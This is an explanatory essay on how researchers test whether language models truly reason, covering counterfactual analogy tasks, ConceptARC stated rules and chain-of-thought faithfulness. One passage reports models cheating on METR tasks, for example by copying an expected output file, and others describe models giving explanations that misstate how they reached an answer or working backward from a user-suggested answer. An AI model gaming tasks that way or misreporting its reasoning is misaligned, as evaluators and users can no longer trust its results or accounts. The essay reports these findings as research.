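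Some changed items keep the task but alter one of its usual conditions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term *counterfactual tasks* for these. One example is addition in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 47 + 38 is 86. A model should do about as well in base nine as in base ten if its procedure for addition is general, rather than tailored to base ten. GPT-4 and three other models of the time scored above chance on most of these tasks, but the results suggested that their ability depended partly on the usual conditions.

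### Items on which the methods disagree

Letter-string analogies are a convenient example. Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified way to study how people make analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the puzzle by supplying a shuffled alphabet, which begins x y l k w b and later contains t n j r q a h, and by moving the last letter two places instead of one. In their version, x y l k changes to x y l b, so t n j r should change to t n j a. The table gives the answers five methods would produce.

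| Method | Answer for i j k l | Answer for t n j r |
|---|---|---|
| Move the last letter as far along the given alphabet as in the example | i j k m | t n j a |
| Recall the answer from training | i j k m | None to recall |
| Give the next letter of the ordinary alphabet | i j k m | t n j s |
| Give the next letter in the alphabet supplied | i j k m | t n j q |
| End with the same letter as the example | i j k e | t n j b |

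Four of the five methods produce the expected answer to the original puzzle, so a right answer is weak evidence for any of them. On the changed puzzle, only the intended method produces t n j a. The wider interval matters as much as the new alphabet, because without it a model could succeed by copying the next letter from the list in the question.

### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Hodel and West were responding to *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; journal version 2023), which tested GPT-3 and students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on letter strings and other analogy problems. The letter-string problems used six transformations, including replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, deleting a repeated letter and sorting the letters. Harder problems also changed the form of the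 second string, for example by reversing it or doubling each letter.

GPT-3 did better than the 57 students who solved the letter strings. Its odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 1.76 times theirs. If the students had answered half the items correctly, GPT-3 would have answered 64 per cent correctly. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of item. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to solve a broad range of new analogy problems without training on them.

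Hodel and West objected that nobody had shown the problems to be new to GPT-3. Web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, and Webb and colleagues had accepted during peer review that some might have been in the training data. On items with the shuffled alphabet and the wider interval, GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent for four of the six transformations. The 121 students who took the changed test did about as well as on the original items. GPT-3 maintained its accuracy on deleting a repeated letter and on sorting, where the answer contains only letters already in the question. Its accuracy also fell on most transformations when Hodel and West widened the interval but kept the ordinary alphabet, so the unfamiliar alphabet can't have caused all the difficulty.

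Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4 per cent, GPT-3 48.8, GPT-4 45.2 and GPT-3.5 35.0. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones and worst on symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder problems because people found those difficult too. When the second string differed from the first in three further ways, people scored 26.0 per cent and GPT-4 19.5.

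If the models had been applying a rule that works for any ordered list, changing the list should have made little difference to their scores. Lewis and Mitchell therefore concluded that the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making. GPT-4 still solved a fair share of the simple problems, so the scores would not have supported the claim that the models could only repeat memorised answers, and Lewis and Mitchell did not make it.

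#### The reply about counting

A shuffled alphabet also requires the test-taker to work out where each letter stands in an unfamiliar list. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models failed because of this extra step, not because of the analogy. Language models of that generation were bad at counting items in a list, so Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs.

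GPT-4 alone solved 21.7 per cent of the problems. When it could run code, it did about as well as people, and the difference was well within chance. It improved somewhat when it could write out its reasoning without running code, but stayed below the human level. As a control, Webb and colleagues told the version that could run code not to do so, and the score dropped to 22.5 per cent. This shows that running code raised the score, rather than some other feature of the upgraded system.

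In an earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) printed one of GPT-4's solutions in full. The string q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote a program that looked up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, which turned the first pair into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 then stated the rule, that the last letter moves two places, and ran a second program that applied it and returned k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or look at positions. GPT-4 did about as well with a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues made up to test this, which is evidence that it had not learned the published items.

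GPT-4 still made 50 errors on 120 problems in that version, and 23 of these followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one problem, x k l y w changed to x y l k w. The intended rule was to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and turns h r q a j into h a q r j. People make such errors at a similar rate. Marking them as plain failures understates the ability of both people and models to find a rule that fits the example.

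The two sides disagree about which skills are part of making an analogy. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify the interval between two letters in only 10.8 per cent of cases. Both findings can be true, because naming the letter after v takes one look-up, while relating v to m means comparing two positions. But recognising how two things are related is a large part of making an analogy, so the code may have done some of the work that the test was supposed to measure. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by converting them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself.

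Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that counting can't explain. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's original study had included number grids with one entry missing, always at the bottom right. A simple grid might have rows of three 6s, three 9s and two 8s followed by a gap. GPT-4 solved 81.0 per cent of these grids, and people solved 71.5 per cent. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere in the grid, GPT-4's score fell to 47.7 per cent, while people scored 77.1 per cent. When asked, GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols, however, hardly affected GPT-4's score or people's.

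#### Later models

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared models from 2024 with adults and with children aged seven to nine on short, easy puzzles. They presented the same puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols.

| Group or model | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
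| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did better than the children with the Latin alphabet and worse with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also checked whether the models could find the neighbours of a letter or symbol in each list. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three lists, with about equal scores, but its analogy score dropped from 68 to 46 per cent. Trouble finding neighbours therefore does not explain the drop, at least for that model. However, the models had to answer within ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room for intermediate steps or code.

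All of these models are now old, and the tests of newer ones are less demanding. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models, Qwen 3-4B and one from Google's Gemma family, largely solved three-letter successor puzzles in the ordinary alphabet after two worked examples. They did worse on predecessor puzzles. After two examples, the Gemma model always copied the unchanged last letter but gave the correct new letter in 23.6 per cent of these puzzles.

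Nobody seems to have published scores on altered alphabets for the large reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. They would probably do much better, because they write out long chains of steps and often run code, and this kind of help brought GPT-4 up to the human level. The results from 2023 and 2024 are evidence only about GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Changed items can also separate models that score the same on a standard test. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) reported an early case. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and researchers used to adapt it to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on further examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies on the same examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only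 in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The changed test included pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't follow from "The doctor visited the lawyer", although both contain the same words. On these pairs, the scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

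A copy that answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first would score 0 on the swapped pairs. It could still do well on the standard test, where sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from each other, so the standard test gave almost no information about whether a particular copy relied on this cue. Even a result on the swapped pairs applies only to the copy that took the test, so "BERT relies on shared words" would describe some copies well and others poorly.

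These copies of BERT are old and tiny by current standards. Companies do not release a hundred separately trained copies of a current model, so outsiders can't find out whether such copies would vary in the same way.

### When the test causes the failure

A changed item can be harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as the argument about counting showed. Testers who look only for successes that come from memory or shortcuts will then mistake a drop in performance for a lack of competence.

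The wording of a question can be enough to cause such a failure. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model follows English grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. The direct method gives the model those words and compares the probabilities it assigns to the next word:

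P("are" | "The keys to the cabinet") > P("is" | "The keys to the cabinet").

The other method puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, so the model also has to report on its own predictions.

Hu and Levy ran both methods on six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words (an archer released "the arrow" or "the interview"), and judging sentences singly or in pairs. The direct method generally did as well as asking questions, or better. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less its results tended to agree with those of the direct method. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammatical pattern.

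Hu and Frank extended the point in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), calling such extra requirements task demands, a term from developmental psychology. Across analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar, more demanding forms of a test produced lower scores. The gap was widest for small models and those with less training. A demanding test can therefore make a small model appear to lack an ability that a larger one has, when part of the difference is in how well they handle the test's extra requirements.

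Direct measurement needs access to a model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI removed some of this access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Millière and Buckner stress that an excuse for a model's failure also needs evidence. Webb and colleagues tested whether trouble with counting explained GPT-4's failures on letter-string problems by letting it run code and then telling it not to. GPT-4 reached the human level with code and fell back without it.

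#### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can grow to any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. They solved small puzzles but none beyond a certain size. This happened even when the question included the procedure for solving the puzzle. The Apple team took this as a sign that the models were not carrying out a general procedure.

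But accuracy would also collapse for a model that does carry out the procedure and makes an occasional slip. If it got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 88 per cent of puzzles with 7 disks (127 moves), 36 per cent with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2 per cent with 12 disks (4,095 moves). Having to write out a long answer is a demand of the test in Hu and Frank's sense. Alex Lawsen also pointed out in a reply that some of the failures were on puzzles with no solution, namely the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study. Slips alone don't explain everything, however, because the Apple team also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed.

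In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls Apple's findings wrong, attributes them to a quirk in how companies trained models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The article gives no test results for this claim, and OpenAI sells the models in question. Bubeck also says that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. The claim is still plausible, because scores on other puzzles have risen considerably since 2025.

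If Bubeck is right, the old collapse is not evidence about current models, but we still don't know whether they have learned the general procedure. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that learning from more examples has mostly just raised the problem size at which newer models fail. If so, their performance should collapse again at some larger size, more steeply than occasional mistakes and length limits would cause. Tal Linzen, one of the three researchers behind the BERT study, told Quanta Magazine that users need a system to apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

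### Judging the route as well as the answer

These tests give credit for a right answer however the model reached it, which makes scores unreliable when a model can get the answer by breaking the rules of the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR reported that the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

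The second figure is more than 23 times the first for the same model and tasks. METR considers neither figure robust and regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The gap still shows how much can depend on a marking decision. A program that only checks the final result can't make this decision. For instance, if the task is to write software that produces a certain output, a model might find the expected output in a file and copy it. Someone has to examine what the model did and decide whether the task allowed it.

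That decision is easy when the model copies the answer file, but harder in the letter-string case. Webb and colleagues considered the code a fair way to count, so they gave GPT-4 full marks for the answers it reached that way. A tester who regards finding the interval as part of the puzzle could give the same answers no credit. Both could agree on what GPT-4 did, but they would be testing for different abilities, and each should report which one.

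### What changed items cannot settle

A lower score on changed items does not show that the model had memorised the original ones. The adding device that uses column addition always carries at ten, so when asked for 47 + 38 in base nine, it returns 85, the same wrong answer as the full table. This shows only that neither can adapt to a new base. It does not show whether either has a general procedure for ordinary addition, which the device has and the table lacks.

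Success on changed items has a different weakness, because it rules out only the alternative methods that the tester thought of. Hodel and West's items rule out the four other methods in the table of answers above, but there may be a sixth that also gives t n j a. More varied items make such a method less likely, since it would have to fit all of them, but as with the addition tables, no finite set of items can rule out every alternative.

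What testers can conclude from success on varied items also depends on what they assume about the test-taker. Millière and Buckner discuss tests of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well on the standard stories as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact, and the model's performance dropped sharply. Ullman added that even success on the changed stories would not establish that the model understands false beliefs. Psychologists accept such tests for children because they have other evidence about how children come to understand minds, such as how early the ability appears. For a language model they would need similar evidence, which more stories of the same type would not provide.

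## Asking the model which rule it used

A tester who can't think of every alternative method might ask the model which rule it used, since the reply may describe one that nobody had considered. But the reply is also an output, and it may not describe the mechanism the model actually used.

### Sorting the rules by hand

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in the format of ARC-AGI-1, built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for 480 test grids in all. The designers wanted the puzzles to be easy for people.

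*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on the puzzles: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, the models received each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, each digit standing for a colour. They had to return the output grid and a rule in plain English. The human answers came from an earlier study, whose participants looked at coloured images, drew their answers with an editing tool and wrote down their rules.

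The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- *Correct-intended* rules fit the examples and use the concept that the designers had in mind.
- *Correct-unintended* rules fit the examples but rely on some other pattern.
- *Incorrect* rules do not fit the examples.

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and leave everything else in place. The table paraphrases four of the rules for it.

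| Solver | Rule | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A human participant | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the highest and lowest coloured regions and keep those in between | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List the shapes from smallest to largest, settle ties by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

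Gemini's rule fits the examples by coincidence, because the objects at the top and bottom also come first in its list. It treats the colour numbers as if their order mattered, although they are arbitrary labels. If a grid has three or more objects and the largest is at the top, the human participant's rule removes that object and Gemini's rule keeps it. Gemini's answer to the test grid was wrong.

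An unintended rule can also lead to a right answer. In another task, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the colour numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This worked on the examples and the test grid, so a benchmark that scores only grids would give Claude the same credit as a person who picked the middle colour.

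### Results with the grids as text

Without programming tools, o3 got 77.1 per cent of the grids right, compared with 73 per cent for people. The table uses runs in which the models could write and run Python code, because Beger and colleagues sorted the rules of all three models only for those runs. The last three columns divide up the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
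|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids therefore came with a rule that missed the intended concept, compared with about 7 per cent for people. In the run without tools, where o3 scored highest, the share was 31.6 per cent. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the text version can substantially overestimate a model's competence at humanlike abstraction.

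Some of the unintended rules used the order of the colour numbers, as Gemini's did. Others gave a separate instruction for each example, or approximated a concept by something that usually goes with it. In a task about finding the bottom shape in an overlapping pile, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. In another task, the only plausible answers were a line along the top or down the right side, so a rule that missed the concept would still be right about half the time. The models' rules also tended to mention cells, rows and numbers, while people more often wrote about objects and shapes.

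Grid scores can also understate a model's ability. Without tools, Claude scored 60.2 per cent under the official marking, which rejects a correct grid in the wrong layout. When the researchers accepted other layouts, its score rose to 72.5 per cent, about the same as people's. The required layout is a task demand of the kind Hu and Frank described.

### Results with the grids as images

The models scored much lower when they received pictures, even when they could use tools. But they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

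| Model | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colours. The researchers found these errors in about half of o3's answers and about three-quarters of Gemini's. A model can evidently work out that the top and bottom objects should be removed and still draw the result incorrectly. When the models work from images, their accuracy therefore underestimates how well they grasp the rules.

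### How firm the comparison with people is

The human figure of 7 per cent is uncertain because the researchers could not classify 18.8 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids. Some were unclear and some did not answer the question. If all of these people had relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the human share would be 26.1 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely. If the unclassifiable rules resembled the others, the share would be about 9 per cent, but better human data could still narrow the gap with o3.

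The same uncertainty affects estimates of how often people and models reach the right answer using an intended rule. o3 did so for about 55 per cent of all 480 grids. The figure for people is at least 54 per cent, and about 66 per cent if the unclassifiable rules resembled the rest. The earlier study did not collect rules for wrong answers, so nobody knows how many people saw the intended rule but drew the grid incorrectly.

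People also saw images, while the models' best results came from digits. People given rows of digits might have noticed the same numerical coincidences. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that others have cited high scores on this text format as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the rules the models stated count against that inference whatever people would do with digits.

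Sorting the rules took judgement, and when four researchers independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on 84.8 per cent on average. The team also ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. The model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54 to 56 per cent of those grids, though the overall share of rules in each class stayed about the same. The study therefore supports a claim about how often a model states intended rules, but not about which rule it will state for a particular puzzle.

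### Newer models

The three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with public weights. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. The original tasks have been on the internet since 2023, so models may have seen them in training, a problem the new tasks avoid.

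The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21 per cent of the tasks but all ten in only 23.17 per cent, so in about 70 per cent of the tasks it was right on some grids and wrong on others. This could happen if the model found a rule that covered only part of the task, or if it found the right rule but often slipped in applying it. For slips alone to explain the pattern, they would have to be fairly common. With one slip in every 20 grids, a model that knew the right rule would get all ten right in about 60 per cent of tasks. Mondorf and colleagues scored grids and did not collect stated rules, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

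Mondorf and colleagues examined the models' internal states after the three examples. In Qwen3.5-27B, tasks that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar states even when the grids looked different. At the layer where this was clearest, two tasks with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations in 73.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was 64.5 per cent for tasks that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts, so the states matched the operations more closely than the designers' concepts. Mondorf and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, because they did not alter the states to test whether the answers depend on them.

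In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) again asked for stated rules, this time from five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The puzzles were the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The models had to write each rule as a Python program, which can be checked by running it, so no one had to interpret English sentences. They also had to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. Each request came in a fresh conversation.

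The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the ordinary test grids, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to pass five tests instead of one. If a model had written a program that worked on all the task's examples, the program agreed with the model's answer to another of the tests 99.1 per cent of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

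The low agreement in the second figure is expected, because any wrong answer must contradict a program that is right in every case. The figure does rule out the possibility that the errors came from the model consistently applying a slightly different rule. Most of the errors contradicted a rule that the same model had correctly written down elsewhere.

This inconsistency may come more from variation between runs than from a gap between stating a rule and using it. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2 per cent when given a single test five times. In a fresh conversation, the model has no record of its earlier program and must work out the rule again. A rule from one conversation is therefore weak evidence about how the model will answer in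 the next.

### Whether the rule produced the answer

The rule a model states usually matches the answer it gives in the same reply. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, even if the grid was wrong. When the tasks were given as text, the rule matched the grid in 98.1 per cent of cases for o3, 94.5 for Gemini and 92.4 for Claude, and the figures for images were similar. The researchers grant that a match does not guarantee that the model used the rule it stated, but they treat the rules as reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

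The match shows that the stated rule and the grid are consistent. The model may have worked out the rule and applied it, or it may have found the grid some other way during the long reasoning before its reply and then composed a rule to fit. Suppose a program looked up each sum in the full addition table, then printed an account of adding the units, carrying if necessary and adding the tens. The account would match all 10,000 answers, but it would be false because the program looked them up.

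When a model's stated rule matches its grid, the match is stronger evidence that the model used that rule if the grid is wrong. A model that attached a plausible rule to its answer would often give the correct rule alongside an incorrect grid. If the stated rule leads to the same mistake as the grid, the two probably have a common source, though that source could be a process that neither of them describes.

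A better check is to use the stated rules to predict how the models will behave on changed items. If models use the order of the colour numbers, their scores should drop when other symbols replace the digits. Beger and colleagues tried this on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with a later model, GPT-5.2. Over two runs it scored 77.2 and 80.8 per cent with digits but 63.2 and 67.1 per cent with symbols such as "!" and "&". Its scores on ARC-AGI-2 also dropped.

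This result supports the idea that models rely on the digits in some way, and it doesn't depend on what a model says about itself. But a model that had practised on many ARC puzzles in digit form would also do worse with unfamiliar symbols, even if it never compared one colour number with another. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they did not run it on the three models whose rules they had sorted.

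### A model that says it carried the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a model giving an account much like the printer's. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. The researchers traced which internal states contributed to the answer and found two parallel paths. One produces a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

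The last-digit path resembles part of column addition, which also relies on stored sums of single digits, but the rough estimate replaces the carry. The method is reliable only if the estimate is within about 5 of the true sum. Otherwise, the nearest number with the right last digit will be the wrong one.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to calculate them. It learned the explanations from people's writing, which describes the method taught in schools. But nobody's writing describes how a network should add in a single step, so training had to produce that method from scratch.

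The example is limited to a small model and a simple sum. Anthropic says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts, so some form of carrying could conceivably take place in the part that the method missed. The model also gave its explanation only when asked afterwards, whereas the ConceptARC models had to give the rule and the grid together, with the rule first. The example shows that a fluent explanation which fits the answer can still describe the wrong mechanism, but it doesn't show that the ConceptARC rules were false.

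Models may nevertheless have some access to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments designed to tell genuine introspection from a made-up account, which nobody can do from conversation alone. Researchers inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model and then asked the model about its state, so they knew what a true report would be. In certain scenarios, models noticed the inserted concept and identified it correctly. Noticing a single concept is much simpler than reporting the steps of a calculation, so this result does not make the account of carrying any more credible, and each kind of self-report needs its own test.

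### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each word goes back into the network as input for the next, so the text could be part of the process that produces the answer, not just a description of it. If so, reading it would show some of the mechanism. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

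Quanta Magazine describes three experiments that cast doubt on this. In 2024, researchers at New York University replaced the chain of thought with strings of dots and found that the dots could serve the same purpose as readable steps. The dots carry no information about the problem, so any benefit must come from the extra computation the network performs while producing or processing them. A chain of thought therefore does not have to be meaningful to help, but the experiment does not show whether models use the meaning when there is some.

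In 2025, Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model the group trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. A reader who judged the answer by those steps would have rejected a correct solution.

The third experiment, by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured the effect of individual reasoning steps. In leading models with public weights, between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had minimal causal impact on the answers to mathematics questions, and the rest had more. Removing half of the steps hardly affected performance. But a redundant step isn't necessarily misleading. If a model adds a column of figures and then checks the total, deleting the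 check will usually leave the answer unchanged, even though the model did carry it out.

Researchers disagree about what a model's chain of thought shows. Kambhampati compares the text to the mumbling of someone trying to jog their memory, where the words hardly matter. Bubeck says the whole point of OpenAI's models is that they reason like a human. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not apply to the strongest systems. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not release the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. After an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, the company published a summary of the model's chain of thought that two experts had rewritten using another model.

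#### Changing a step in a sum

The most detailed evidence comes from *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study of how GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, adds two three-digit numbers. To find 111 + 435, the model typically writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers prepared 256 such chains and changed a digit in one step, for example by making the second step begin with 611 instead of 511. The model should then write 641 if it uses the written number, but still write 541 if it gets the intermediate sum from somewhere else.

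On average, the model's next output followed the altered number in 39.3 per cent of cases. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. The original question was still in its input, so the model could work out the sum without the written steps.

Kang and colleagues then let the model continue writing after the change and read through 60 of the results.

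| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging the error in its steps | 13.3% |
| Added an odd extra step that made the error harmless | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

The odd extra steps are the clearest sign that the model had an answer before it wrote the justification. In one case, the researchers changed the sum 252 + 175 so that the next step added 500. The model then subtracted 325 and arrived at the correct total, 427. It is hard to explain why it subtracted 325 unless it had already worked out the total, or at least that the number to add was 175. The corrections are harder to interpret, because a model could write the same words either because it relies on its steps or because it already had the answer and could detect the mismatch.

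The experiment may also underestimate how much the model normally relies on its steps. Once the model has detected an error, it may stop using the text and compute the sum another way. Kang and colleagues found evidence of this when they changed the number inside the network and left the text alone. Changes in the middle layers, after the model could have checked its input, made it follow the altered number far more often than changes in the early or late layers.

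They chose three-digit sums because a model may be able to do them with or without written steps. On a problem too hard to solve without written steps, the model would have to rely on them more. Faithfulness can also vary within the same model. Anthropic found that when Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, its internal states included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer, it worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it. A general verdict on whether written reasoning is faithful would therefore be misleading, because faithfulness depends on the problem and on what else is in the prompt.

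### Using an explanation to predict

A stated rule or a chain of thought may still be worth reading if it helps people predict what the model will do. It only needs to match the model's answers to do this. In the ConceptARC study, someone who had only the stated rule could have reconstructed the model's grid in more than 90 per cent of cases. The unintended rules are particularly useful because they can show where the model is likely to fail. Gemini's rule about size and colour numbers suggests that it will fail when the largest object is at the top, which people couldn't tell from a correct grid.

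However, the ConceptARC match is between a stated rule and the grid in the same reply, whereas a useful rule would predict answers the model has not yet given. The changes between runs suggest that a rule from one reply will often fail to predict the next one. To test this directly, researchers could show one group of people a model's stated rule and another group only its earlier grids, then ask both to predict its answers to new puzzles. If the first group did better, the stated rules would be useful whether or not they described the mechanism.

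An explanation can predict a model's right answers but not its errors. Claude's account of carrying gives the correct result for every sum, and a reader would expect from it that mistakes occur when the model forgets to carry, which can happen only if the units digits add up to ten or more. The two paths that Anthropic found could fail on other sums. For 42 + 36, where there is nothing to carry, combining a rough estimate of 72 with a last digit of 8 would give 68 instead of 78. A user who relied on Claude's explanation would check only sums with a carry and miss this error.

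## Inferring the mechanism from the pattern of behaviour

Researchers can also use the sum 42 + 36 to test how a model adds, without asking the model to describe its method. A model that carries should answer 78, while one that combines a rough estimate with a last digit may sometimes answer 68. Suppose a model that carries slips and answers 68 once in 1,000 attempts, and a model that estimates gives that answer once in 20. An answer of 68 is then 50 times as likely from the model that estimates. An answer of 78 is almost no evidence of carrying, because it is only about 1.05 times as likely from a model that carries as from one that estimates.

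In general, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(behaviour | mechanism A) / P(behaviour | mechanism B).

Observed behaviour can help us choose between two mechanisms only if they predict different behaviour. If they predict the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 1. Even when the behaviour favours one of the two, a third mechanism may predict it better than either.

Linguists have long argued about two mechanisms. A *rule model* extracts general statements from the words it learns and applies them to new words. An *exemplar model* stores the words themselves and handles a new word by its similarity to them. The two give the same answers on a perfectly regular pattern, so a language model's success with regular grammar is not evidence that it uses rules.

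### Turning invented adjectives into nouns

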